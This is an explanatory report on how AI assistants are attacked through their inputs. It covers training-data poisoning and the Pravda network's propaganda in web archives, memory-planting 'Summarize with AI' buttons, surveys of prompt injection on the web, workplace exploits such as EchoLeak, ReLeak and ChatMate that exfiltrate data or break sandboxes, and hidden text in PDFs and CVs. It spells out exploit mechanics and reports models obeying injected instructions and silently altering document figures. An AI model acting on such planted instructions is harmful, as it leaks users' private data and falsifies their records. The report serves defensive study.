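The researchers could test older material by giving the model the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it continued with the rest. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also completed a Chinese state broadcaster's press release and gave the correct phone number and web address for a company named in another release.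 A model could presumably memorize a scammer's support number the same way, and taking down the page would not remove the number from the model.

Being in the archive did not guarantee that the model would memorise a page. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site in the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced none of the material that DFRLab tested. Meta removes duplicates and filters pages for quality, which may have excluded the site. Or the model may have been trained on the pages without memorising them, because each text appeared only a few times. The websites of Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, mostly failed to get their articles into the archive because they load them with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run. The archived pages that DFRLab checked were empty.

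DFRLab's test shows that propaganda reached the training data and that the model learned some of its text. A model can continue an RT article from its opening without presenting the article's claims as true when it answers questions. To find out whether the propaganda changed the model's answers, someone would have to ask an assistant trained on the same data about the laboratories.

### What 250 documents can and can't do

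In the October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues needed no more than about 250 documents to make the largest model output gibberish after a trigger phrase, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The extra text probably failed to dilute the poison because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase. The 250 documents therefore supply nearly all the training examples of what follows that phrase, however much clean text is added.

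Accounts of the Pravda network have overstated this result. DFRLab says that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models, and Centrum.cz says that 250 can get a piece of information into a model. The experiment made models react in a narrow way to a phrase that ordinary users would not type. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, while the model DFRLab tested had 405 billion.

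A false belief must also surface when people ask about the subject in their own words, and it must survive the kind of later training that weakened the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' test. On a well-covered subject, it competes with accurate text too. Training data that includes Pravda's articles about NATO troops fighting in Ukraine will also include thousands of other accounts of the war, many of which contradict Pravda's.

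An obscure claim is more like the trigger phrase. If the only pages about 13 laboratories in Armenia are Pravda's, clean text contains little to contradict them, however much of it the model is trained on. A small, fixed number of documents might then be enough to plant the claim, but Souly and colleagues did not test this, so their experiment provides no threshold. The 40,000 English Pravda pages are 160 times the 250 documents in that experiment, but that ratio can't be used to estimate how many false claims a model will adopt.

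### What dataset builders have done since 2023

The attacks that Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described in 2023 rely on changing a page at the right moment, either between its listing in a dataset and its download or just before a Wikipedia snapshot. Pravda's operators don't need to time their changes because they publish openly and wait for a crawler. The hashes that six of the ten collections adopted therefore do little to keep Pravda articles out.

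Links in Wikipedia articles give the network a slower route into training data than a well-timed edit. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in many Wikipedia language editions, including 28 in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar. Taking snapshots at random times would not keep out a link that stays in an article for months. Wikipedia's editors would have to remove it, and small editions have fewer of them.

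Many developers, including Meta, filter their text before training, but outsiders can rarely check what the filters remove. ASP notes that developers seldom disclose how they collect and clean their data, and that nobody outside knows whether they deliberately exclude copies like Pravda's. Common Crawl collected far more of the network's English pages in late 2025 than a year earlier, well after Viginum had exposed the network. DFRLab recommends auditing such archives and removing the propaganda before training. It considers smaller developers and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, most at risk because they rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter them rigorously.

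Blocking the network's domains would be the simplest filter, but the network has moved to new domains several times, and NewsGuard points out that the same false stories would remain on the sites it copies. Software that detects near-identical text would catch copied articles on any domain. Machine translations would be harder to match, and the network publishes in dozens of languages.

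## Instructions planted in web pages and "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some website owners write instructions to the AI system, rather than false content like that in the Pravda network's pages and the scammers' PDFs. Some try to get those instructions into a user's saved memory. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft described companies doing this with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A visitor who clicks one expects a summary of the page, but the link also contains an instruction for their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

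Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the post's introduction). They came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the businesses was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of sales copy for the assistant to memorise. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

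### From one click to a stored preference

Most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, so clicking a link can open the assistant with the prompt already filled in. Microsoft says in one place that the assistant runs the prompt immediately and in another that the text appears in the input field, so whether the user must press a key probably depends on the assistant.

The prompts Microsoft found typically combine a request for the summary the visitor wanted with a request to remember the site as an authority in future conversations. The assistant receives both as a single message from its user. One safeguard against indirect prompt injection in Microsoft's Copilot assistant separates the user's instructions from outside content. This helps less against a prefilled link, because the site's text arrives where the user's own words would be.

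An assistant's saved memory can include a user's explicit requests, such as to always write formally. If the assistant follows an instruction in a company's "Summarize with AI" button to remember the company as a trusted source, it saves that note alongside the user's real preferences. When the user asks weeks later which accounting software to buy, the model may receive the note along with the question, even if the company has since removed the button.

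A note that favours one company does less damage than the instructions Rehberger planted in ChatGPT's memory, but it is harder to recognise as planted because the user might plausibly have asked for it.

### Attempts and changed memories

Microsoft's figure of 50 is a count of attempts. Several more things have to happen before an attempt affects someone's decisions, and there is much less evidence that they do.

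| Step | Evidence in Microsoft's post |
|---|---|
| A company writes a link with a request to remember it | 50 distinct examples |
| Someone clicks the link | No count |
| The assistant saves the request | A demonstration with a fictional website |
| A later answer favours the company | An invented story about a finance chief choosing a cloud provider |

A link in an email doesn't show that an assistant's memory changed, and Microsoft doesn't document any real user's assistant saving such a request. Its warning that readers' assistants "may already be compromised" is therefore speculation, but it is reasonable because the demonstration suggests that the method can work.

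Microsoft says that how well these prompts work varies between assistants and has changed over time. In Copilot, it filters known injection patterns, lets users see and control what the assistant has saved, and monitors for new kinds of attack. These safeguards don't protect users of other companies' assistants. Microsoft also says it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in multiple cases, but it doesn't say how many cases it retested or how many still worked.

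The marketers' own evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Microsoft traced the trend partly to CiteMET, a free software package for adding the buttons to a website. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025), by the marketer who devised the method, shows charts of visits to his site from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. But readers who click a button and then follow the summary's link back to the site would produce such visits even if the assistant saved nothing. Yesilyurt also says the method wasn't working for people on ChatGPT's free plan.

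### Counting instructions on the public web

Instructions written into the pages themselves are easier to count, because researchers can search a web archive for them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. Some came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped matches that had the same context, checked them by hand, and kept 12,075. These were on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 in every million. The paper calls the practice "widespread", which is a strong word for that rate, although a phrase search misses instructions that are worded differently.

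In April 2026, Google reported a search of the same archive, which publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Google also started by searching for typical phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published a report based on the company's own monitoring data.

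| Survey | Sample | Detection | Share judged malicious | Evidence that an attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | Phrases, then Gemini, then human review | Not stated | None |
| Palo Alto Networks | Own monitoring data, size not stated | Not explained | At least 38% had aims it grades as high or critical severity | None |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion pages, plus results from two internet-scanning services | Phrases, then manual checks | No single figure; 10% promotional, 0.1% data theft | 1.6% of laboratory runs |

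The 38% is the sum of four categories: destroying data (14.2%), getting past AI content moderation (9.5%), promoting harmful sites (8.1%) and making unauthorised payments (6.2%). Another 24.8% fell under "others", so the true share could be higher. The most common single aim, at 28.6%, was to make the AI system produce irrelevant text.

Palo Alto Networks grades each instruction by the harm it would do if it worked, not by how likely it is to work. A hidden instruction for an AI agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even on a page where it may be a joke. Google found similar commands to delete a user's files and classed them as "malicious", but considered them unlikely to succeed. It attributed most of what it found to individual website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks.

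Khodayari and colleagues sorted 15,387 instructions, including those from the scanning services, by purpose. An instruction could have more than one. About 58% were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense, and the most common template asked for random numbers. The paper classes these as offensive, but a site owner using them to spoil a scraper's data would consider them self-defence. Instructions meant to protect personal information or copyright made up 27%, and those meant to reveal whether a visitor was a bot made up 20%. Only 13 instructions were meant to steal data.

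The closest match to Microsoft's prompts was a group of 542 instructions that told the model to cite the page as an authority. All but one came from the same template on a single host. Users, such as people writing in comment sections, added only 1.8% of the instructions in Common Crawl, while site operators added 80.6%.

Palo Alto Networks reported one case that was clearly meant to help a fraud. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments contained hidden instructions telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The company counted 24 injection attempts on the page, but says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in real use.

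### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions they had found on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the page containing each instruction, supplied in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still obeyed it.

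Models followed the planted instructions more often when they received plain text (3.9% of runs) than when they received the page's HTML (1.1%). The HTML often reveals that a passage is invisible to readers, and text extraction in an ingestion pipeline removes those clues. However, part of the gap exists because about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, as many pages were too long for some models.

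The plain-text rate may also understate the danger. Many of the instructions in the collection were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page, and text extraction would have removed any of these in the sample before the page reached the model. The test covered only summarising, so it can't show whether an agent with access to a payment account would have sent the money that some of the pages in Palo Alto Networks' report demand.

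### What the surveys can miss

Google reports that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and sees this as growing interest among attackers. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. One with 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one with 2 billion.

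Researchers who search for known phrases can miss instructions that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found tried to replace the model's task, and they advise defenders to look for such wording first. But they had searched largely for that wording. Forcepoint, another security company, used four similar phrases to find the cases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. A search for those phrases would miss a polite request to summarise an article and remember its publisher, so these surveys are little help in estimating how many websites carry the buttons that Microsoft described.

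### Where marketing becomes poisoning

Microsoft compares the buttons to adware, software that shows people advertisements they never agreed to. Yesilyurt calls them "SEO for AI memory". He argues that every indexed website already feeds language models, and that the buttons merely let a publisher decide how its content first reaches an assistant. He also suggests that shops use them before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants have the brand in memory when the sales begin. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* likens them to social media share buttons and describes the clicks as "user-initiated shares".

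Comparing the button to a share button is fair for the summary but not for the memory instruction, because people who share an article on social media know what the button does. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, objected that the link doesn't disclose that it will add the site to users' ChatGPT memory. Careful users can find the instruction by hovering over the button to read the full address, or by reading the prompt once it appears in the assistant, but the button's label gives them no reason to check.

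Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* reports that hundreds of bloggers are experimenting with such buttons, with labels such as "Remember this site". A reader who clicks that label is asking for something like a bookmark. Putting the same stored request behind a "Summarize with AI" label is deceptive, even if the site is excellent and the assistant would have recommended it anyway.

The buttons' defenders also argue that each click affects only one person's assistant. OnMetrics points out that the buttons don't retrain the model or change Google's rankings. That limits how many people each click can affect, but it also makes the bias hard for outsiders to detect. A researcher who tests ChatGPT from a new account will get answers without the planted preference, and the affected user has no unbiased answer to compare with their own. Google's spam policy covers answers in Google Search, but not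 what another company's assistant has saved.

Some prompts are one-sided but don't include an instruction to remember anything. CXL's *Testing LLM briefing CTAs* describes buttons on the website of Birdy, a service for tracking competitors. One button sends the assistant a prompt to explain how Birdy helps company founders, using only Birdy's own site, and to highlight the benefits. The answer will read like an advertisement, and a user who doesn't notice the prompt may mistake it for independent advice. But the user has at least asked about Birdy, and unless the assistant automatically saves something, the prompt won't affect later questions about other products.

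### Controls for saved memory

An assistant could ask for confirmation before it saves anything to memory from a prefilled prompt. It should show the exact sentence to be saved and state that it came from a link, because people who only wanted a summary will probably click "yes" to a vague request. If the assistant asked about every entry, users would soon learn to approve without reading. It could instead save requests that the user typed, such as to remember a nut allergy, without asking, and seek confirmation only for text that arrived through a link, web page or file. This wouldn't protect users who had been persuaded to paste in a prompt, since pasted text looks much like typed text.

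If users can view and edit an assistant's saved memories, they can remove planted entries that get past other defenses. In Copilot's settings, users can delete individual memories or turn the feature off, and ChatGPT has a similar page. But Microsoft doubts that people who suspected a problem would know how to check. Those who do check may find an entry calling a financial blog a trusted source and not remember whether they asked for it.

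Each entry should therefore record its provenance, including the date, the text that prompted it and the page or link that text came from. An entry marked "saved on 3 March from a button on this blog" is much easier to judge than the preference alone. If the assistant's operator later learns that a link is abusive, the operator can use these records to find the entries that the link created in other users' accounts.

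Employers can do part of this without looking at the assistant's memory. Microsoft has published searches that security teams can run over email and Teams messages to find AI assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Customers who use its link-checking service can also see who clicked. But a click doesn't show that the assistant saved anything, so someone still has to check its memory.

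## Shared files and emails in workplace assistants

A workplace assistant that reads company email can pick up a stranger's instructions when it searches the inbox to answer an employee's question. The employee doesn't have to click anything, whereas a "Summarize with AI" button does nothing until someone clicks it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers questions using the user's mailbox, Teams chats and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. Only employees can ask it questions, but outsiders can add to the material it searches. Anyone who has an employee's address can send an email or a calendar invitation, suppliers and customers share files with staff every day, and many organisations invite strangers to send documents, for example when they advertise a job. The assistant searches this material together with contracts, salary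 tables and other confidential records.

A workplace assistant reads both a stranger's email and an internal salary table with the employee's access rights, so if it follows instructions in the email, the sender gains some use of those rights. These are often broader than they need to be. ITWeb's *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot* points out that access granted for a project may remain after the work has finished. The article, which promotes a paid assessment of this problem, cites a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK, in which only 43% said their organisations had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying such tools.

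### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a method of stealing data from Copilot by sending one email. The fullest account is *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), by the leader of the research team that found it. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

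The attacker sent the email to an employee and could have used any sender address. Microsoft runs classifiers meant to recognise injected instructions before they reach the model, but they missed this message. Ravia says that training such a classifier takes many real examples, which are scarce. Work emails also contain many legitimate instructions for their recipients, so a command is not suspicious in itself.

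The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message. Ravia's team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or whether it compared embeddings at all, so they wrote one long email with sections on many everyday office subjects, such as taking leave. If the pipeline stored these sections as separate chunks, it could retrieve the email for many different questions. In the team's tests, Copilot retrieved it when asked about various topics, but Ravia doesn't say how many questions the team tried or how often this worked.

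Once the email was in the model's context, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically fetched the image, which meant sending out the address with the stolen text inside it. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, and the Copilot page restricted where the browser could load images from. The researchers found gaps in both. The image restriction let the browser contact one of Microsoft's own services, which passed the request on to an outside server. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of its references, so the employee would have had no reason to look at it.

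The attack could have taken anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. This is only part of what the employee can open. If someone asked only about the leave policy, the context would mostly contain documents about leave, and a merger plan would be at risk only if Copilot had also retrieved it during the conversation.

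According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised its patch in May. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in a Spanish government database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, but its one-sentence description doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and customers didn't need to act. Ravia also writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

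Customers have to rely on Microsoft's account of this. An affected employee would have seen a normal-looking answer, and a company's own network monitoring would be unlikely to flag the request carrying the data because it went to a Microsoft address. Microsoft ran the servers on both sides of that request, so it was in the best position to look for abuse.

In their academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It worked against a real product, but the only known uses were tests by researchers. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post on Ravia's article. In the usual version he describes, the data leaves when someone clicks a link. EchoLeak used an automatic image request instead, so no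 click was needed.

### GeminiJack and Slack AI

Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of assistants for companies, had a similar flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that the security firm Noma found it in June 2025 and told Google the same day. Noma named the flaw GeminiJack and disclosed it in December. It also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google service for building search tools.

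SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that an attacker could extract corporate data just by sending a Google document, calendar invitation or email that contained instructions. As with EchoLeak, the data left when the browser tried to load an image. The calendar invitation is worth listing as an entry point because people may not think of one as a document that an assistant reads.

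Noma showed the theft in a video and worked with Google on a fix, which was in place by November 2025. According to SC Media, Noma says Google has not disclosed the technical details of the fix, so outsiders can't tell whether Google changed how its assistants treat text from strangers or only blocked the image request. Noma describes GeminiJack as an architectural weakness, and blocking the image request alone would leave such a weakness in place.

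An older case shows that the attacker can be someone inside the company. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* described an attack on the assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Someone who posted instructions in a public channel could make Slack AI reveal data from private channels that the poster couldn't read. The victim didn't have to be in the public channel.

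Slack announced a patch the next day. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* stresses that the attacker had to be a user of the same workspace, and describes the danger as phishing links that Slack AI would deliver to people in private channels. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* mentions both theft and phishing. The attack was less serious than EchoLeak because it required an account, but that protection had already begun to weaken on 14 August 2024, when, as PromptArmor noted, Slack AI started reading uploaded documents and Google Drive files as well. An employee who uploaded a customer's PDF could then expose Slack AI to text from an outsider who had no account.

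### New routes out of Copilot in 2026

Researchers kept finding ways to get data out of Copilot after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another flaw that could disclose information without any user action, also with a severity of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes one from March 2026 that required user action and had a severity of 7.1. Both flaws are listed as not exploited.

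On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. SecurityLab.ru's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026) describes them. All three started, like EchoLeak, with an email that the employee didn't have to open. What differed was the way out:

- In one attack, the browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's Bing servers passed the data on to an outside site.
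- Another used Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot created. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in the tests they sent out confidential data one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file.
- The last used Copilot's code interpreter, an isolated environment (a "sandbox") in which the assistant runs programs. Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves it, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data out directly.

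Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed one on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November. On the day of publication, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), which draws on a report by BleepingComputer, gives the same account of how the attacks began. ReLeak suggests that Microsoft had made it harder to get data out by some routes since 2025, but had not reliably stopped Copilot from following instructions in a stranger's email. More such flaws may come to light, partly because searching for them is becoming easier. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases and analyse Copilot's refusals.

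HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* describes ChatMate, an attack on Copilot's code interpreter found by the data security company Rubrik. The victim had to upload the attacker's document to Copilot. Hidden instructions in the document then made Copilot break out of its sandbox and open a two-way connection to the attacker. In Rubrik's demonstration, the attacker typed requests, such as one to copy out every document containing passwords, and the victim's Copilot answered them. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded document.

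With EchoLeak, the attacker had to specify what to steal before sending the email, whereas ChatMate let the attacker read one answer and then decide what to ask for next. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine running it did. Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 bounty. Rubrik presented the work in August and again in November.

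Aim, Cato, Noma and Rubrik sell security products, and Ravia's article ends by recommending his company's guardrails. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about words like "critical", but Microsoft's confirmation, fixes and bounty payment support the central claim that the attacks worked.

### Finding one message among thousands

A planted email may have to compete for retrieval with thousands of other messages. Researchers have often skipped this step, for example by having the user ask about the "latest email" and making sure it was the malicious one. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues argue that this left the practical danger unclear. They tested whether planted text could reach the model through an ordinary question and then make it act.

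In one study, researchers used 11 public collections, which range from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and cover news, finance, medicine and other fields. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one malicious text and checked whether it appeared among the five passages closest to the question. A text containing only the malicious instruction, with nothing added to make it relevant, never appeared among those five.

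That result is less reassuring than it seems, because the bare instruction only told the model to answer "Yes" and contained nothing about the subject of the question, so a search by meaning was unlikely to return it. A real attacker can write about the subject, as Ravia's team did.

Chang and colleagues developed an automated way to add a few words that made the planted text more similar to the question. With about ten extra words or word pieces, the text reached the top five results almost every time in most collections. In the two hardest collections, it typically did so more than 80% of the time with about 15 extra words or word pieces. The paper's abstract gives near-100% retrieval for all 11 collections, which overstates the results for those two.

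The number of documents made no visible difference. Success depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine passage matched the question, since the planted text had to match it more closely. In a medical collection where that passage's similarity averaged 0.64, the attack never failed. In the largest collection, the average was 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 when it failed. A company with 50,000 messages can therefore be an easy target on a subject that only three of them discuss. An employee's question about a new supplier may be such a case, similar to a data void in web search.

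The study's attacker can't read the collection or inspect the models and can add only one text per question, but must anticipate the question and be able to query the application's embedding model. The attacker doesn't need the question's exact wording, since rephrasing it lowered retrieval by less than 10% in most collections. Not knowing the embedding model is a bigger obstacle. Texts prepared with seven other embedding models reached the top five results of OpenAI's model only 0–30% of the time, compared with 90% for texts prepared with OpenAI's own. At least when Ravia wrote, an attacker targeting Copilot would have had to guess which embedding model it used. An attacker who knows the model can prepare a text for one question for as little as $0.21.

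To test something closer to a workplace assistant, the researchers used real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They chose a user with at least 50 sent and received emails, had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions that this user might often ask, and planted one email for each question. The assistants ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and could search the mailbox, send messages and run programs. The table shows the strongest attack's results, averaged over five runs.

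| What the planted email was meant to achieve | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give the attacker's answer | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an email the assistant sends | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the planted instructions into that email too | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run a program that steals server login keys | 2% | 22% |
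| The same theft, with several cooperating agents | 80% | 36% |

The planted email reached the top five in 98–100% of cases, so the differences come almost entirely from what the model did next. GPT-4o readily sent emails but rarely ran the malicious program. When several agents shared the work, its success rate at stealing the keys rose from 2% to 80%, the paper's headline figure. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent running the program trusted another agent's request because it never saw the email behind the request.

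The email test also suggests that an attacker may not need the new technique. An older, simpler method, which repeats the expected question, reached the top five every time in four of the five set-ups. When the goal was to send links to all contacts, it succeeded in 99% of GPT-4o's runs, about the same as the stronger attack. However, a long-serving employee's mailbox could contain far more competing messages than the minimum of 50 in this study. The researchers also wrote their malicious emails for the same ten questions they later asked.

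Another test measured how often the planted text made 12 open models answer "Yes" to questions about the 11 public collections. The paper describes the success rate as often close to 100%, but its results for the 132 pairs of model and collection average about 65% and go as low as 10%.

None of the three defences in the study reliably stopped the attack. Rephrasing the user's question had little effect, and a filter for unnatural-looking text worked only until the attacker adapted to it. Randomly masking words in the documents made almost no difference. The researchers didn't test the added keyword search and reranking that OpenAI's file search uses, or defences that examine the text after retrieval. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants, but ReLeak shows that an email could still be retrieved and influence Copilot in 2026.

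### Three conditions for data theft

Willison calls the combination behind EchoLeak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. An assistant with all three is open to data theft. The cases differ technically, but they all fit this description.

| Case | Attacker's text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
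| EchoLeak | Email | Whatever was in Copilot's context | Image address |
| GeminiJack | Document, invitation or email | Company data in Google's services | Image address |
| Slack AI | Post in a public channel | Private channels | Link shown to the victim |
| ReLeak | Email | What the employee could access | Image, generated file or code interpreter |
| ChatMate | Uploaded document | Documents and meeting summaries | Code interpreter |

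Theft requires the assistant to read the attacker's text, read private data, and be able to send data out, so a developer can prevent it by removing any one of these from a request. Suppose an employee asks for help preparing for a meeting with Harlow Printing, the invented supplier whose bank details an attacker tried to change. The assistant finds Harlow's latest email and an internal note on the highest price the company would pay. Even if the email contains instructions to steal the note, the theft fails if the assistant hasn't read the email, hasn't read the note, or can't send anything out.

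Leaving out the email or the note makes the assistant less useful, because the employee needs both to prepare. Ori Lahav, who presented ChatMate, says the three elements that make assistants useful also create the risk. The loss is small for some requests. An assistant summarising a stranger's email rarely needs to search the payroll folder, and one answering a question about payroll can usually ignore mail from outside. Separate indexes and trust labels can enforce these limits. Reviewing employees' permissions also helps, but it can't keep all private data out of the assistant's reach, since the employee's own mailbox is private.

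Blocking the routes by which data can leave an assistant inconveniences users least. Hardly anyone needs an assistant's answer to load a picture from an unknown server, and people can approve an outgoing email before the assistant sends it. But developers can't easily be sure they have blocked every route. EchoLeak and ReLeak both used permitted Microsoft services that passed data on, so a list of trusted addresses offers little protection if one of them forwards requests. Each new feature, such as generating files or running code, may contact a server that the developer hadn't considered. Developers should block the routes they know about, and keep strangers' text away from the most sensitive records in case they have missed one.

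Saved memory can also bring the three conditions together across separate requests. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack, named CoSnitch by the security firm Varonis, in which a web page could put instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked for a summary. The main attack began with a clicked link rather than an indexed message, and Microsoft has patched it. If an assistant stores instructions on Monday and opens a confidential file on Thursday, a check limited to the sources for Thursday's request will find no outside content.

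### Altered documents

An attacker can falsify a company's records without sending any data out. *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot in Word that the researcher Håkon Måløy disclosed on 28 July 2026. When Copilot used his malicious document as a source for a quarterly report, it halved every financial figure. It then copied the document's hidden instructions into the report in small white type and mentioned neither change.

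The user had to start a drafting or editing task, but didn't necessarily choose the malicious file. In Måløy's test, Copilot searched OneDrive for material and picked up a fake market analysis stored outside the folder with the other sources. He then removed the fake analysis and gave Copilot only the first report as the basis for the next quarter's. Copilot halved the figures again and passed the instructions on to the new report. The source was now the company's own report, so a rule that treats only outside files as untrusted would have let it through.

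Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft 144 days before he published it. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, blocked his original wording and moved Copilot to a newer model. He says a reworded version worked on an even newer model the next day, and that the attack was still possible when he published. Microsoft says its classifiers help block high-risk prompts but may not be available in every Copilot scenario. He reports no attacks outside his tests.

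Måløy advises users to review attached documents before asking Copilot to draft anything, and to check the result before sharing it. A user who compared the figures with the original accounts would see that Copilot had halved them, even without noticing the hidden instructions.

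## Manuscripts, CVs and web forms submitted by strangers

A company can tell its assistant to ignore email from unknown senders, but a recruiter can't ignore CVs from unknown applicants. Conferences that collect manuscripts and sales teams that publish enquiry forms also have to accept documents from strangers. Many of these strangers have a stake in the outcome. As Barach points out in *ResumeShield* (2026), an LLM that screens CVs judges applicants on material they supply themselves.

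An applicant who plants instructions in a CV has to reckon with a recruiter opening the file. The usual solution is hidden text.

### The text layer and the rendered page

A PDF contains instructions that a viewer program follows to draw each page. Text extraction software usually skips the drawing and collects the characters stored in the file, known as the text layer, so it also collects text hidden from human readers. Other software turns each page into an image and reads the letters with optical character recognition (OCR), so it works from roughly what a person sees.

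*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested how this difference affects common tools by placing hidden sentences above the title of a research paper.

| Tool | White text on white | Tiny text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (web version) | Read it | Read it |
| PyMuPDF, a text extractor | Read it | Read it |
| Mistral OCR, given the PDF | Read it | Read it |
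| Mistral OCR, given page images | Missed it | Missed it |
| Gemini (web version) | Missed it | Missed it |

The same OCR product gave opposite results depending on whether it received the PDF or images of its pages. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* describes a similar test. Most open-source parsers returned invisible text, but some cloud services did not, probably because they convert pages to images first.

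*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that covered Word documents and web pages as well as PDFs. It tested 19 techniques on five popular data loaders, the programs that open files and extract their text for a RAG system. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. Some techniques added hidden content and others obscured existing content, so a document can also mislead an application because text is missing from its text layer. The paper also reports high success rates on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants. The 74.4% figure covers only the loading stage, and a model that receives a hidden instruction may still ignore it.

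People can hide text by matching its colour to the background, shrinking it, placing it outside the visible page or behind another element, or putting it in a layer that the viewer doesn't display. Barach also lists comments, metadata, and invisible characters inserted between ordinary ones. A custom font can display one set of letters while the file stores another, so a reader can see a normal copyright notice where the extractor finds an instruction. This method leaves no white or tiny text to look for. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) showed that standard PDF features alone can make the extracted content differ arbitrarily from the visible page.

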